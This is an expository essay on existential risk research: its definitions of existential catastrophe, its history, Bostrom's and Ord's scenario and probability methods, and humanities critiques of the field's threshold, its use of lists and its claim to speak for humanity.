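# Humanities and science-studies critiques of existential risk research: method, unpredictability and democratic legitimacy

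## What existential risk research is, and who criticises it

Existential risk studies is the academic study of human extinction and other disasters that would permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Researchers in the field ask what could cause such a disaster, how likely it is, how bad it would be and how to prevent it. Possible causes include nuclear war, asteroid impacts, climate change, engineered diseases and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The field took shape in the early 2000s. Philosophers, literary scholars, social scientists and some of its own researchers have since objected to its methods and to the authority with which its researchers speak.

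### What counts as an existential risk

The standard definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His paper *Existential Risks* (2002) classifies risks by the scope and intensity of the harm. Scope may be personal, local or global. Intensity may be "endurable", meaning that people can recover from the harm or find ways to live with it, or "terminal", meaning that it kills them or permanently cripples their prospects. A stolen car is a personal, endurable harm, a genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal. Bostrom defined them as risks of an outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world war fought with conventional weapons would not qualify, nor would a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten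 years, because humanity could eventually recover from either. Bostrom added that an endurable risk may still be very serious.

Eleven years later, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) reworded the definition to cover threats of either "premature" extinction or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The word "desirable" matters because somebody has to decide which development qualifies. Bostrom listed four ways to lose the potential. Humanity may die out early, survive but never reach "technological maturity", reach it in a dismally flawed form, or reach it in good shape and ruin its prospects afterwards. By technological maturity he means a level of economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible. "Humanity" here covers all intelligent life that originates on Earth, so descendants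 who had altered themselves into a new species would still count. Bostrom wrote that permanently preventing all such alterations might itself be an existential catastrophe.

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gives the shortest definition of an existential risk, as one that threatens "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" (quoted from his book in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*). Ord explained that by referring to humanity he did not mean to exclude animals, the environment or any species that may succeed *Homo sapiens*. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) had three kinds of catastrophe in mind: extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and a permanent dystopia in which civilisation continues but is worth little or nothing.

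A global catastrophic risk is a looser category, and researchers disagree about how much harm it requires. Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, wrote of death and destruction on a global scale. A Future of Humanity Institute web page from the same year, also titled *Global Catastrophic Risks*, includes a disaster with 10 million deaths but not one with 10,000. The Institute's researchers saw no need to set an exact threshold between the two. A stricter definition requires the death of about a tenth of the world's people, now some 800 million, or comparable damage. SJ Beard and Emile Torres include it among several definitions in their history of the field, a chapter of Beard and Hobson's *An Anthology of Global Risk* (2024). A pandemic that killed 100 million people would meet the Institute's definition but not the stricter one, unless its other damage made up the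 difference.

Suppose a nuclear war kills half the people on Earth. Under all three definitions, the war is a global catastrophe, but whether it is also an existential one depends entirely on what happens afterwards. If the survivors rebuild within a few centuries, it is not existential, because the harm was endurable in Bostrom's 2002 sense and humanity keeps both the potential for desirable development in his 2013 definition and Ord's longterm potential. If they never rebuild, the same war is existential under all three definitions, as a terminal harm in the first, permanent stagnation in the second and an unrecoverable collapse in Ord's. People living at the time might be unable to tell which kind of catastrophe they were in.

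Hilary Greaves, also a philosopher at Oxford, took up this difficulty in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023). She began with the simplest definition, extinction alone, and found that it needed correcting. Humanity will end at some point, if only because the universe will run down, so only an early end can be a catastrophe. It is also not a loss in itself if *Homo sapiens* evolves into something else. Even with these corrections, the definition is too narrow, because it leaves out a world dictatorship that never falls, a war without recovery, and climate change that permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support.

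Greaves then considered defining an existential catastrophe by the value an event actually destroys. On this definition, helping a stranger across a road could turn out to be an existential catastrophe if an untraceable chain of effects led from it to a permanent dictatorship a century later. Greaves did not think this odd result ruled the definition out, but she leaned towards a definition based on loss of expected value, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all outcomes. On this approach, an event can count as a catastrophe because it makes the prospects much worse, before anyone knows how things turn out. She suggested, without claiming to prove it, that "potential", properly understood, amounts to expected value. She also noted that philosophers disagree about whether early extinction would be enormously bad, or bad at all, which depends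 on what makes a future good.

### Three ideas behind the field

Many of the field's founders drew on transhumanism, total utilitarianism and longtermism. Transhumanism is the view that it is good to change human beings with technology, perhaps into something no longer human. Total utilitarianism is the view that the best outcome has the greatest sum of well-being, so that extra happy lives make the world better. Not every utilitarian agrees that extra happy lives do this. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that utilitarians "are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Longtermism gives great weight to the people of the far future, who may vastly outnumber those alive now. Strong longtermism is the view that, in the most important cases, the best choices today are those with the best expected effects on the far future.

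A person can hold transhumanism, total utilitarianism or strong longtermism without holding the others. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, two researchers of existential risk, named the combination of all three the "techno-utopian approach", a critical label, and regard it as the field's founding outlook.

### Institutions and waves

Writers and scientists worried about the end of humanity long before existential risk research was a field. Mary Shelley imagined it in her 1826 novel *The Last Man*. In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other prominent scientists warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might cause it. These warnings mostly concerned one danger at a time, whereas Bostrom treated all such dangers as a single subject.

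In 2005 he founded the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied existential risk until it closed in 2024. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge was founded in 2012, and the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, in 2014.

In their chapter for Beard and Hobson, Beard and Torres divide the field's history into three waves. The first came in the 2000s, from transhumanists such as Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. They feared that the technologies they hoped for might destroy humanity before it could enjoy them. They mostly sorted dangers by cause and looked for a point at which to stop the trigger from leading to disaster.

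Effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good, brought the second wave from about 2009. Effective altruists ranked causes by how important, neglected and tractable they were, which led many of them to AI safety and biological dangers. They also encouraged people to put a probability on any outcome, even with very little evidence, and to revise it as more came in.

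The third wave began in the late 2010s, with researchers who drew on disaster studies, environmental science and public policy. They focus less on single triggers and more on the conditions in which a trigger occurs. Earthquakes, for example, kill people mostly through the collapse of buildings that people have put where earthquakes happen. Many of these researchers have no interest in transhumanism or utilitarian ethics, and some are hostile to both.

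The division into waves is rough. Beard and Torres write that individual scholars have moved from one wave to another without greatly changing their views, and that the later waves did not replace the earlier ones. They also place themselves in the third wave, so they are writing a history in which they took part. Noah Taylor nonetheless used the same scheme in *Existential Risks in Peace and Conflict Studies* (2023), where he described first-wave scholars as trusting technology to lead humanity into a posthuman state.

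### The critics and their charges

Some of the critics work in the humanities, often in critical theory, where scholars examine what power relations a way of thinking expresses or hides. The Frankfurt School of German philosophers and sociologists began this tradition, which is broader today. Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods take this approach. In *Endgame Philosophy* (2021), the first chapter of their book *Calamity Theory*, they object that Bostrom set the bar for an existential risk "incredibly and unnecessarily high", which puts historical violence on a planetary scale in a lesser category.

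Other critics come from science and technology studies (STS), whose scholars study how people make scientific knowledge and technology in laboratories, companies and governments, and how the results shape society. They treat a forecast of disaster like any other scientific product, and ask who made it, with what tools, and what it leads people to do. They also distinguish risk from ignorance, where nobody knows the probabilities or all the possible outcomes.

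Other critics, including Cremer and Kemp, work within the field and want to keep studying extinction, but with different methods and many more people taking part.

The groups overlap. Torres, who helped write a history of the field, also published the essay "Against Longtermism" in 2021. Tom Hobson, who co-edited the anthology containing that history, warned with Olaf Corry in *Global Policy* in 2023 that measures to secure humanity might serve dominant interests presented as humanity's own.

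The critics don't agree with one another either. Beard and Torres see the field as maturing and growing more varied. Cremer and Kemp, as Beard and Hobson summarise them, see competing groups and forces that work to keep the field close to its founding ethics. Cremer and Kemp also propose a better way to study extinction, whereas Schuster and Woods question why the threshold for existential risk should be so extreme.

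Critics of existential risk research repeatedly question its method, its handling of unpredictability and its legitimacy. They argue that scenarios and numerical estimates do not suit disasters that have never happened and that would arise from the workings of whole societies. They also argue that the field's members draw strong conclusions about futures that nobody can foresee, and that a small and unusual group speaks for all of humanity without having been appointed to do so.

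### The debate in dates

- 2002: Bostrom, then at Yale University, publishes *Existential Risks* in March.
- 2003: The cosmologist Martin Rees publishes *Our Final Century* and puts the chance that civilisation survives the next hundred years at perhaps 50%.
- 2005: The Future of Humanity Institute opens at Oxford.
- 2008: The Institute holds a conference on global catastrophic risks in July, the month in which Bostrom and Cirkovic publish their collection of essays by 25 experts.
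- 2012: The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk opens at Cambridge.
- 2013: Bostrom publishes his revised definition.
- 2014: The Future of Life Institute opens. Seth Baum and Itsuki Handoh link the study of extinction with research on the limits of the Earth's natural systems, an early step towards the third wave.
- 2018: Researchers at Cambridge and Copenhagen publish schemes that classify catastrophes by the systems that fail and the weaknesses that let them fail.
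- 2020: Ord publishes *The Precipice*, and Beard and Torres the first version of their history.
- 2021: Schuster and Woods publish *Calamity Theory*. In December Cremer and Kemp release *Democratising Risk*, their critique from within the field.
- 2023: Greaves surveys the rival definitions, and Hobson and Corry publish their warning about security.
- 2024: The Future of Humanity Institute closes. Beard and Hobson print Cremer and Kemp's critique as the second chapter of their anthology, directly after the field's history.
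- 2026: Four questions remain in dispute: whether anyone can give such risks a probability, what follows if the future is unpredictable, whom the field represents, and who may decide what to do.

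## The case for studying extinction by scenario and number

Existential risk researchers mostly work with scenarios of how a disaster might happen and rough estimates of how likely each scenario is. Bostrom conceded in 2013 that no rigorous statistical or scientific method gives precise probabilities for most of the risk. He and other defenders of the approach argue that the usual ways of learning about danger fail for extinction, and that people must still decide how much effort to put into preventing it.

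### Why trial and error fails

Societies have learned to manage most dangers by suffering from them. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that hazards such as car accidents, influenza, the Chernobyl and Bhopal industrial disasters and both world wars had shaped people's attitudes to risk in this way. Nobody can learn from extinction, because nobody survives it. In other existential catastrophes, such as a permanent dictatorship, people survive and may understand what went wrong, but by definition they cannot put it right.

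Bostrom concluded that people have to foresee such dangers and pay to prevent them before any has occurred. He doubted that existing institutions and moral norms would be enough, since they developed in response to other kinds of disaster. In 2013 he called getting the precautions right the first time "a tall order". He also warned that a bad attempt could do harm, because governments might use speculative dangers as an excuse for aggression, oppressive security services or cuts to civil liberties, and this might increase existential risk.

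Trial and error is still somewhat useful. Bostrom noted that measures that contain ordinary epidemics, such as monitoring and stockpiling medicine, would also reduce the risk of an existential one. His argument against relying on trial and error applies best to dangers with no smaller version to learn from.

### What a clean past proves

Humans have survived for hundreds of thousands of years. This is weaker evidence than it looks that natural causes are unlikely to drive them extinct soon, because people can only look back on a past that they or their ancestors survived. Bostrom, Milan Cirkovic and Anders Sandberg call the resulting distortion an "anthropic shadow".

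Imagine 1,000 planets where intelligent life is on course to evolve. Over a million years, giant asteroids strike half of them, and nine in ten strikes kill the ancestors of the future intelligent species. Intelligent life then appears on 550 planets: the 500 that no asteroid hit and the 50 where the ancestors survived a strike. Scientists find a crater on only 50 of those 550 planets, or about 9%, although asteroids struck 50% of the original planets. If every strike had been lethal, no scientists would find a crater, however common strikes were.

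How far this reasoning undermines the human record is uncertain. In 2002 Bostrom wrote that if life on most Earth-like planets dies out before intelligence evolves, observers would still find themselves on one of the lucky planets, and their luck so far would be no reason to expect more. But he also saw a possible reply, that if natural disasters often sterilised planets, people might expect to find themselves at a more primitive stage than they are. Settling the matter would require working out which group of observers people should compare themselves with, and Bostrom thought nobody had done so.

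By 2013 Bostrom was treating humanity's long survival as real evidence that natural risks are small, and he mentioned the anthropic shadow only as weakening this evidence "to some extent". He also had other evidence, such as records of past impacts. By a figure he had used earlier, an object at least a kilometre wide hits the Earth about once in 500,000 years, and one that could end humanity would probably have to be larger.

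People have survived asteroids and volcanoes for a very long time, but they have no such history with engineered viruses or advanced AI, so the human record doesn't help in judging the risk from new technology. Bostrom expects most of the existential risk in the coming century to come from human activity, both for this reason and because of the particular ways he thinks new technologies could go wrong.

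### Building scenarios

Bostrom described a direct and an indirect method for estimating the risk without a record of past cases. The direct method is to list the ways in which humanity could fail, give each a probability, and subtract their sum from one to get the chance of success. A scenario shows what its probability depends on. In one of his, microscopic machines copy themselves and consume living things. To judge how likely this is, he asked how much harder it would be to build a defence than the machines, how long governments could control the technology, and whether AI far more capable than humans would arrive first.

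Some scenarios have a partial precedent. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice accidentally created a form of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated mouse it infected and half of the vaccinated ones. The virus does not affect humans. Bostrom used the case to show that scientists can make a disease far deadlier without meaning to, and may then publish how they did it.

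The indirect method relies on general facts about the world instead of guesses about particular technologies. For example, astronomers have seen no sign of alien civilisations, so at least one step between a lifeless planet and a civilisation visible across space must be extremely unlikely. If that step is still ahead of humanity, most civilisations may destroy themselves before they reach it. Bostrom thought the argument showed little, because the unlikely step could just as well be in the past, such as the origin of life or of complex cells.

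Bostrom also warned that people may judge a scenario's probability by how good a story it makes. They see many films in which heroes defeat an invasion and hardly any in which humanity suddenly dies out, so they may overrate the first possibility and dismiss the second. He added a category for dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

Adrian Currie, a philosopher then at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argued in *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science* that ordinary science is too cautious for research on existential risk. He pictured a research problem as a space of possible solutions. In a "cold" search, scientists methodically try solutions close to what they already believe. In a "hot" search, they make long jumps. Someone who sees the sequence 1, 3, 5, 7 will probably guess that 9 comes next, but the decimal digits of 359/2645 also begin 1, 3, 5, 7,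 and the next digit is 2. A creative scientist, in Currie's sense, is more likely to try such a distant solution.

Currie uses the study of dinosaurs as an example of a science becoming more creative. For over a century palaeontologists divided all dinosaurs into a "bird-hipped" and a "lizard-hipped" group. In 2017 Baron and colleagues reanalysed the evidence and drew a very different family tree. Their critics recovered the old tree, but with so little support that researchers could not choose between the two trees from the data. Researchers could now pursue hypotheses that the old division had excluded.

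Currie argues that the way scientists organise and reward research encourages cold searches, while existential risks call for hot ones because they are complex and mostly without precedent. Currie therefore calls for incentives suited to the subject, and for researchers to draw on many disciplines and take opportunities as they come.

Currie's argument does not justify all speculation, and he admitted that his definition of creativity does not clearly separate a creative search from a chaotic one. Palaeontologists can at least check a bold idea against fossils, but people who study unprecedented disasters often have no comparable check, so a bad idea may last longer. Currie also pointed out that a community of cautious researchers can search widely if its members start from very different beliefs. His reasoning therefore supports recruiting varied researchers as much as making bold guesses.

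### Why researchers give numbers

Some probabilities measure how often an event happens, such as the share of drivers who crash in a year. Researchers cannot count human extinctions, so they use probability in another sense. Bostrom uses it to mean roughly the degree of belief that an ideally reasonable observer would have given the available evidence. In this sense, a cave is unsafe if a traveller cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives in it, even if the cave is empty.

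The first atomic bomb test was risky in the same sense. Some people feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom counts the test as an existential risk at the time, because the people deciding could only go by what they knew. Greaves compared probability based on available evidence with objective chance, which doesn't depend on what anyone knows. She leaned towards using the evidence-based kind to define existential catastrophe, partly because an objective chance may change with the terms used to describe the world, such as those of biology or politics.

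Defenders of explicit estimates argue that everyone who sets priorities already relies on implicit ones. A government that spends nothing on a danger is acting as if the danger were too small, or too hard to reduce, to be worth the money. The Stern Review, a 2006 report for the British government on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% chance of human extinction each year to work out how much weight to give future benefits. As Bostrom noted, that adds up to 9.5% over a century. Leaving the figure out would have implicitly set the chance of extinction at zero. Stating it allowed other people to see it and object.

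A very low risk estimate needs particular care because the person who made it may be wrong. Suppose physicists calculate that an experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the Earth, but there is a one-in-1,000 chance that they have made a serious mistake, in which case the real danger is one in 1,000. The possibility of a mistake adds a risk of one in a million, a thousand times the calculated risk. Bostrom took this point from Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Sandberg, and argued that such mistakes may account for most of the risk in cases that scientists understand poorly.

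Estimates for existential risk as a whole are much higher. In 2002 Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25%, though he set no time limit. In 2013 he reported that people who had examined the question typically gave 10–20% for the century. In an informal poll, experts on various global catastrophic risks had given a median estimate of 19% for extinction by 2100, though he warned that they might not represent experts in general.

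In *The Precipice*, Ord gave the most detailed set of figures, estimating the chance of an existential catastrophe from each cause within the next hundred years.

| Cause | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| **All natural causes** | **1 in 10,000** |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
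| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| "Naturally" arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| AI with goals that conflict with human values | 1 in 10 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 |
| **All human-made causes** | **1 in 6** |
| **Total** | **1 in 6** |

Ord grouped ordinary pandemics with the human-made risks because farming, cities and travel affect how diseases emerge and spread. If the causes are independent, his separate figures combine to about 18%, or slightly more than one in six.

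He intended the figures to show the right order of magnitude, and wrote that each could easily be three times too high or too low. He used numbers because a phrase such as "a small risk" means different things to different readers. The figures also allow for the efforts he expected people to make to reduce the risks. Without those efforts, his estimates would have been substantially higher.

Even such rough figures can help to set priorities. Ord put the risk from AI at 100,000 times the risk from asteroids, so AI would still be by far the larger risk even if both estimates were wrong by a factor of three in opposite directions. The same errors could reverse the order of AI and engineered pandemics, which he put only a factor of three apart. Critics doubt that anyone can estimate these risks even this closely.

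### Bostrom's calculation

Future people cannot vote, protest or pay for their own protection, though they might gladly pay if they could. Bostrom argued that this makes existential safety harder to provide than most public goods, which benefit people whether or not they pay. A country that reduces the risk captures only a small part of the benefit, and so does the whole present generation. Future people's interests affect the decision only if people alive today speak for them.

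Bostrom used a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit to show how much might be at stake. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed most people see the greater difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because the survivors of the first could have descendants for perhaps a billion years.

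Bostrom then estimated the size of the loss. He assumed that a life normally has positive value, that two similar lives have twice the value of one, and that a life's value doesn't depend on when it takes place or whether the person already exists. If a billion people can live on Earth at any one time for a billion years, the total is 10¹⁸ years of life, or 10¹⁶ lives of 100 years each.

Bostrom next considered reducing existential risk by "a mere one millionth of one percentage point", or one in a hundred million (10⁻⁸). Multiplying 10¹⁶ lives by 10⁻⁸ gives 100 million lives, which matches his statement that such a reduction is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives.

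His second comparison is miscalculated. He assumed that people would settle other parts of the universe and that most future minds would run on computers. On his figures, one star could power 10⁴² operations a second and a human mind needs 10¹⁷, so one star could support 10²⁵ minds at once. He estimated that the part of the universe people could reach would support 10⁵⁴ years of life, or 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. He gave this number only a 1% chance of being correct, which leaves 10⁵⁰ expected lives. He then multiplied that by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰.

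The product is 10³⁰ lives, but in the version of the paper on his website, Bostrom describes it as a hundred billion times the value of a billion lives, which is 10²⁰ and therefore ten billion times too small. He also equates the 10⁵⁴ years of life with 10⁷¹ computer operations, which at his own rate would be enough for only 10⁵⁴ seconds. Neither error weakens his argument, because the first understates his case and the second is not part of the comparison.

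The assumption that humanity will last matters much more. If the Stern Review's 0.1% chance of extinction each year never fell, humanity could expect to survive for about 1,000 years, not a billion. With a billion people alive at a time, the expected future would shrink from 10¹⁶ lives to 10¹⁰, and Bostrom's tiny reduction in risk would be worth 100 lives instead of 100 million. His calculation therefore depends on the risk eventually becoming very small. He gave three reasons to expect this once humanity reaches technological maturity, though they are also predictions about the distant future: a disaster on one planet could not destroy settlements on many, fewer dangerous technologies would remain to be discovered, and people would have superintelligent advice.

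Discounting makes a similar difference. If people value each year's benefits 1% less than those of the year before, the whole billion-year future counts for about as much as the next 100 years would without a discount. The same reduction in risk is then worth about ten lives. Bostrom rules out discounting by assuming that timing does not matter, and many philosophers agree with him that a person's welfare matters equally whenever the person lives.

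Bostrom argued from the size of the possible loss that people who want to benefit humanity as a whole should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He calls this rule "maxipok" and offered it as a rule of thumb, since people have other moral aims as well. It differs from the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. The worst case is always extinction, because some cosmic accident could destroy the Earth whatever people do, so anyone who followed that rule would assume extinction was coming and enjoy the time left.

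Maxipok has unusual consequences for charity. Bostrom wrote that one might conclude that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk is worth more than saving a billion lives for certain. He acknowledged in a footnote that this kind of reasoning faces unresolved problems with extremely small probabilities and infinite values.

### Which arguments depend on total utilitarianism

The arguments about trial and error, the anthropic shadow and explicit estimates concern what people can know, so they do not depend on a particular theory of what is good. Bostrom's calculation does, because he counts the lives that extinction would prevent as a loss on the same scale as deaths, as total utilitarians do. Someone who shares Narveson's neutrality about making happy people cannot simply add up those 10¹⁶ lives.

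The argument for speaking on behalf of future people depends only partly on utilitarianism. Many people who are not utilitarians believe they have duties to later generations, such as not leaving them under a permanent dictatorship. Extinction is a harder case because it would leave no later generations to complain. Greaves wrote that it is less clear what theories focused on benefits and harms to particular people imply about how bad extinction would be.

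Those theories still give weight to everyone alive today. With a world population of about 8 billion, reducing the risk of imminent extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million existing people in expectation. This version of the argument depends on the risk being large and reducible. A reduction of one millionth of a percentage point, which Bostrom valued at 100 million lives, would save only 80 people now alive in expectation.

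Bostrom also collected non-utilitarian reasons to prevent extinction. The philosopher Robert Adams sees the future of humanity as a shared project, which includes the search for knowledge, the improvement of society and people's hopes for their grandchildren. He thinks people owe this project some loyalty, and extinction would end it. People may also have a duty to pass on what their ancestors left them. Religious believers may think it wrong to destroy what God made. And anyone who thinks genocide is wrong, and no less wrong when it is larger, has reason to think that killing everyone is at least as wrong.

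Bostrom also made a democratic argument. If most of the world's people would favour reducing existential risk after informed discussion, anyone who believes public deliberation should decide policy ought to favour it too, even if they give future people no say. He called it plausible that most people would, but reported no such discussion.

He also argues from uncertainty about morality. People may be badly mistaken about what makes a future good, and extinction would end any chance of finding out. They therefore have a reason to keep humanity going and to improve its judgement, whatever they now believe about value.

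Some philosophers doubt that extinction would be a great evil. James Lenman, for example, has argued that it largely does not matter when humanity ends, provided it is not too soon. Some people give preventing suffering much more weight than creating happiness, and others think humans harm animals so much that an early end would be an improvement. Greaves pointed out that even people with these views are likely to regard some other existential catastrophes, such as a permanent totalitarian regime, as terrible.

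Bostrom recognised that these moral views all support preventing extinction but may differ widely on how much priority it deserves. Someone who shares Adams's loyalty to the human project has good reason to help protect it, but need not accept that a one-in-a-hundred-million reduction in risk is worth more than saving a million lives.

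## The critique from literary and critical theory

In *Calamity Theory*, Schuster and Woods reject the special status that Bostrom and Ord give to extinction. Schuster studies American literature and ideas about the environment. The podcast *The Good Robot*, which interviewed him, summarised the book as arguing that transhumanists prize human intelligence above all other species, assume that genocides matter less than mass extinctions, and speculate about the future without thinking historically.

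*Calamity Theory* is a short book with three chapters, on the threshold for existential risk, the use of probability and the meaning of the word "existential". The Portobello Bookshop's page on it reprints the publisher's description of the series, which is for work "between fresh ideas and finished books", and quotes a reviewer who called the book "slender but essential". Most of the book's evidence comes from Bostrom, above all from his 2002 paper. Schuster and Woods read that paper closely, much as they might read a literary text, looking for what its categories leave out and what Bostrom takes for granted. Close reading is a good way to find omissions and assumptions, but it cannot be used to estimate how likely a virus or an asteroid is to kill everyone.

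### Genocide and the threshold

Bostrom's example of a local, terminal risk was the genocide of a whole people, which he noted had happened to several American Indian nations. In *Endgame Philosophy*, the book's first chapter, Schuster and Woods point out that world wars, mass enslavement, the Black Death and AIDS also fall short of his threshold for existential risk. Bostrom called such events tragic for the people they affected, but "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life" for humankind as a whole. In 2013 he printed a graph of world population and remarked that the Spanish flu, two world wars and the Holocaust "scarcely register" on it. Schuster and Woods accept that he was not denying the suffering, but they object that he treated the graph's rising line as proof that none of these events was existential.

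A defender of the definition can answer that it sorts disasters by what humanity permanently loses, not by how bad they are. But genocide is also irreversible for the people it destroys, which is why Bostrom classed it as terminal, and only its scope keeps it out of the existential category.

The answer does not meet the objection when Bostrom uses the category to set priorities. Suppose a government can either stop a genocide that would kill a million people or reduce the risk of extinction by one in a hundred million. By Bostrom's calculation, the reduction is worth at least a hundred times as much. Maxipok is only a rule of thumb, so it does not commit him to letting the genocide go ahead, but his calculation still ranks stopping it lower.

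Schuster and Woods also argue that genocide meets Bostrom's own definition, because its perpetrators want to permanently remove some ways of being human from the Earth and impose a new one. The political philosopher Hannah Arendt described the concentration camps as laboratories in which totalitarian regimes tried to change human nature. Bostrom and Ord count permanent dystopias as existential catastrophes, so they would include such a regime if it conquered the world and never fell, but not if other countries defeated it after ten years. Arendt's argument is therefore a reason to study genocide as one path to a permanent dystopia, but not to count every genocide as an existential catastrophe.

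A danger that could strike any group is different from one that could kill every group at once, so it also doesn't help much to say, as Schuster and Woods do, that everyone still faces the threat of genocide.

Their case is better on the meaning of "potential". They quote the writer Winona LaDuke, who says that more than 2,000 Indigenous nations have gone extinct in the western hemisphere and that one more disappears from the Amazon every year. LaDuke connects these losses with the disappearance of plant and animal species in the same places. The end of a small nation hardly affects humanity's potential if that means the economic and technical power Bostrom calls technological maturity, but if potential includes the variety of ways people can live, humanity has already lost part of it for good. Bostrom's phrase "desirable future development" does not settle which view is right.

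### Peoples whose world has already ended

Bostrom dates the first human-made existential risk to 1945, when physicists tested the atomic bomb. Kyle Whyte, a Potawatomi scholar whom Schuster and Woods quote, objects to treating the present danger as unprecedented. He writes that Indigenous peoples already suffered under colonialism the hardships that many non-Indigenous people most fear from climate change. Their ecosystems and economies collapsed, species vanished, and colonisers drove them from their land and broke up their cultures. Many Indigenous people therefore see themselves as living after an apocalypse. Whyte thinks that calling the danger new distances people from past violence and belittles what the survivors know.

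The date of 1945 can stand, since it marks when people first seemed able to kill everyone. Whyte's argument matters more for Bostrom's case against trial and error, because a collapse, unlike extinction, has partial precedents. Researchers asking whether survivors of a nuclear war could rebuild have good reason to study peoples who lost most of their members and land but kept their language, law and way of teaching children. Their experience is only partial evidence, since a worldwide collapse might leave no one outside it to trade with or flee to. It also doesn't apply to an engineered virus that leaves no survivors.

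In *Worlding beyond 'the' 'end' of 'the world'* (2020), Audra Mitchell and Aadita Chaudhury argue that much Western writing about apocalypse expresses fear for a world organised around white people. They contrast it with futures imagined by Black and Indigenous writers and other writers of colour, for whom the end of the present order may be a beginning.

Their question applies well to scenarios of collapse. If banks, power stations and governments failed everywhere, someone who relied on all three would lose far more than someone who had rarely used them. A researcher who calls this "the end of civilisation" is treating the first person's life as the standard. The question applies much less to extinction, which would kill both people.

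### What the counts of papers show

Bostrom has often said that scholars neglect human extinction. In 2013 he illustrated this with a search of Scopus, a database of academic papers, which found 900 papers on dung beetles and fewer than 50 on human extinction. Schuster and Woods repeated the search in March 2020 with more search terms, and also searched JSTOR, which mainly covers the humanities and social sciences.

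| Search term | Scopus, Bostrom | Scopus, Schuster and Woods | JSTOR, Schuster and Woods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dung beetles | 900 | 2,103 | not given |
| Human extinction | fewer than 50 | 100 | 66,809 |
| Genocide | not given | 7,166 | 43,926 |
| Extinction | not given | 138,280 | 134,089 |
| Existential risk | not given | a little over 100 | a little over 100 |

Bostrom's search found more than 18 results on dung beetles for every one on human extinction. When Schuster and Woods repeated the comparison, they found 21. Their additional search terms showed that scholars write a great deal about mass death under other names. Schuster and Woods conclude that Bostrom found neglect because he searched only for his own terms. They add that a search for nuclear war, pandemics or engineered bioweapons also finds a huge amount of research.

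Some of these counts are less informative than they seem. Schuster and Woods warn that psychologists use "extinction" for the fading of a learned response, which inflates the count. The JSTOR figure for "human extinction" is also suspiciously high, at half the figure for "extinction" alone and far above the figure for "genocide". JSTOR searches full text, so the search may have counted any article that contained both words, however far apart. Scopus searches mostly titles, abstracts and keywords, so its figures are hard to compare with JSTOR's.

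Such a count shows how many authors use a phrase. Nearly everyone who studies dung beetles calls them dung beetles, but someone who studies how soot from burning cities would affect harvests may never write "human extinction". Bostrom's comparison therefore understates how much research is relevant to extinction. Even a perfect count would not prove neglect, because neglect depends on how much research the subject needs. If extinction matters as much as Bostrom thinks, 7,000 papers might still be too few.

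Schuster and Woods also make the reverse charge, that people who study existential risk show a "stunning lack of attention" to genocide research. Their counts cannot support this either. They would need to check how many of the hundred or so papers that use the phrase "existential risk" cite scholars of genocide, and they report no such check. Bostrom's papers do support the smaller claim that he took his examples from genocide without drawing on the people who study it.

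### Lists, jargon and "humanity"

In 2002 Bostrom sorted existential risks into four groups with names inspired by T. S. Eliot's poem "The Hollow Men" (1925). A "bang" is a sudden extinction. In a "crunch", humanity survives but can never become posthuman. In a "shriek", it reaches only a narrow form of posthumanity, and in a "whimper" it reaches a form that slowly gives up what people value. Schuster and Woods accept the use of metaphors but ask why Bostrom chose these and whether they rest on science, philosophy or his own authority.

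Schuster and Woods concede that Bostrom's lists are clear and quick to read, like a briefing for a government, but they argue that a list hides its assumptions. A reader who sees nuclear war and the failure to become posthuman under neighbouring headings may accept without argument that they are the same sort of thing. A list of dooms also creates urgency, which favours action by experts over debate among citizens. Schuster and Woods note that Bostrom cites few philosophers and infer that he finds traditional philosophy too slow for the emergency.

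The critics are right about the headings, because the grouping does imply a philosophical claim. Their wider charge, that lists replace argument, is harder to sustain. Bostrom gave reasons under many of his headings, including the one on self-copying machines, and he answered rival moral theories in his 2013 paper. A critic of that paper has to identify a faulty premise, whatever the paper's style.

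Schuster and Woods also object to jargon, although they admit to using plenty themselves. Their most serious example is the word "humanity". The Frankfurt School philosopher Theodor Adorno warned that the word can become an empty form of privilege, because anyone who acts in humanity's name can pass off a private interest as a public one. Hobson and Corry later gave a similar warning about measures to secure humanity. Schuster and Woods apply Adorno's point to the population graph, where humanity is a single rising line and the deaths of particular peoples are not visible.

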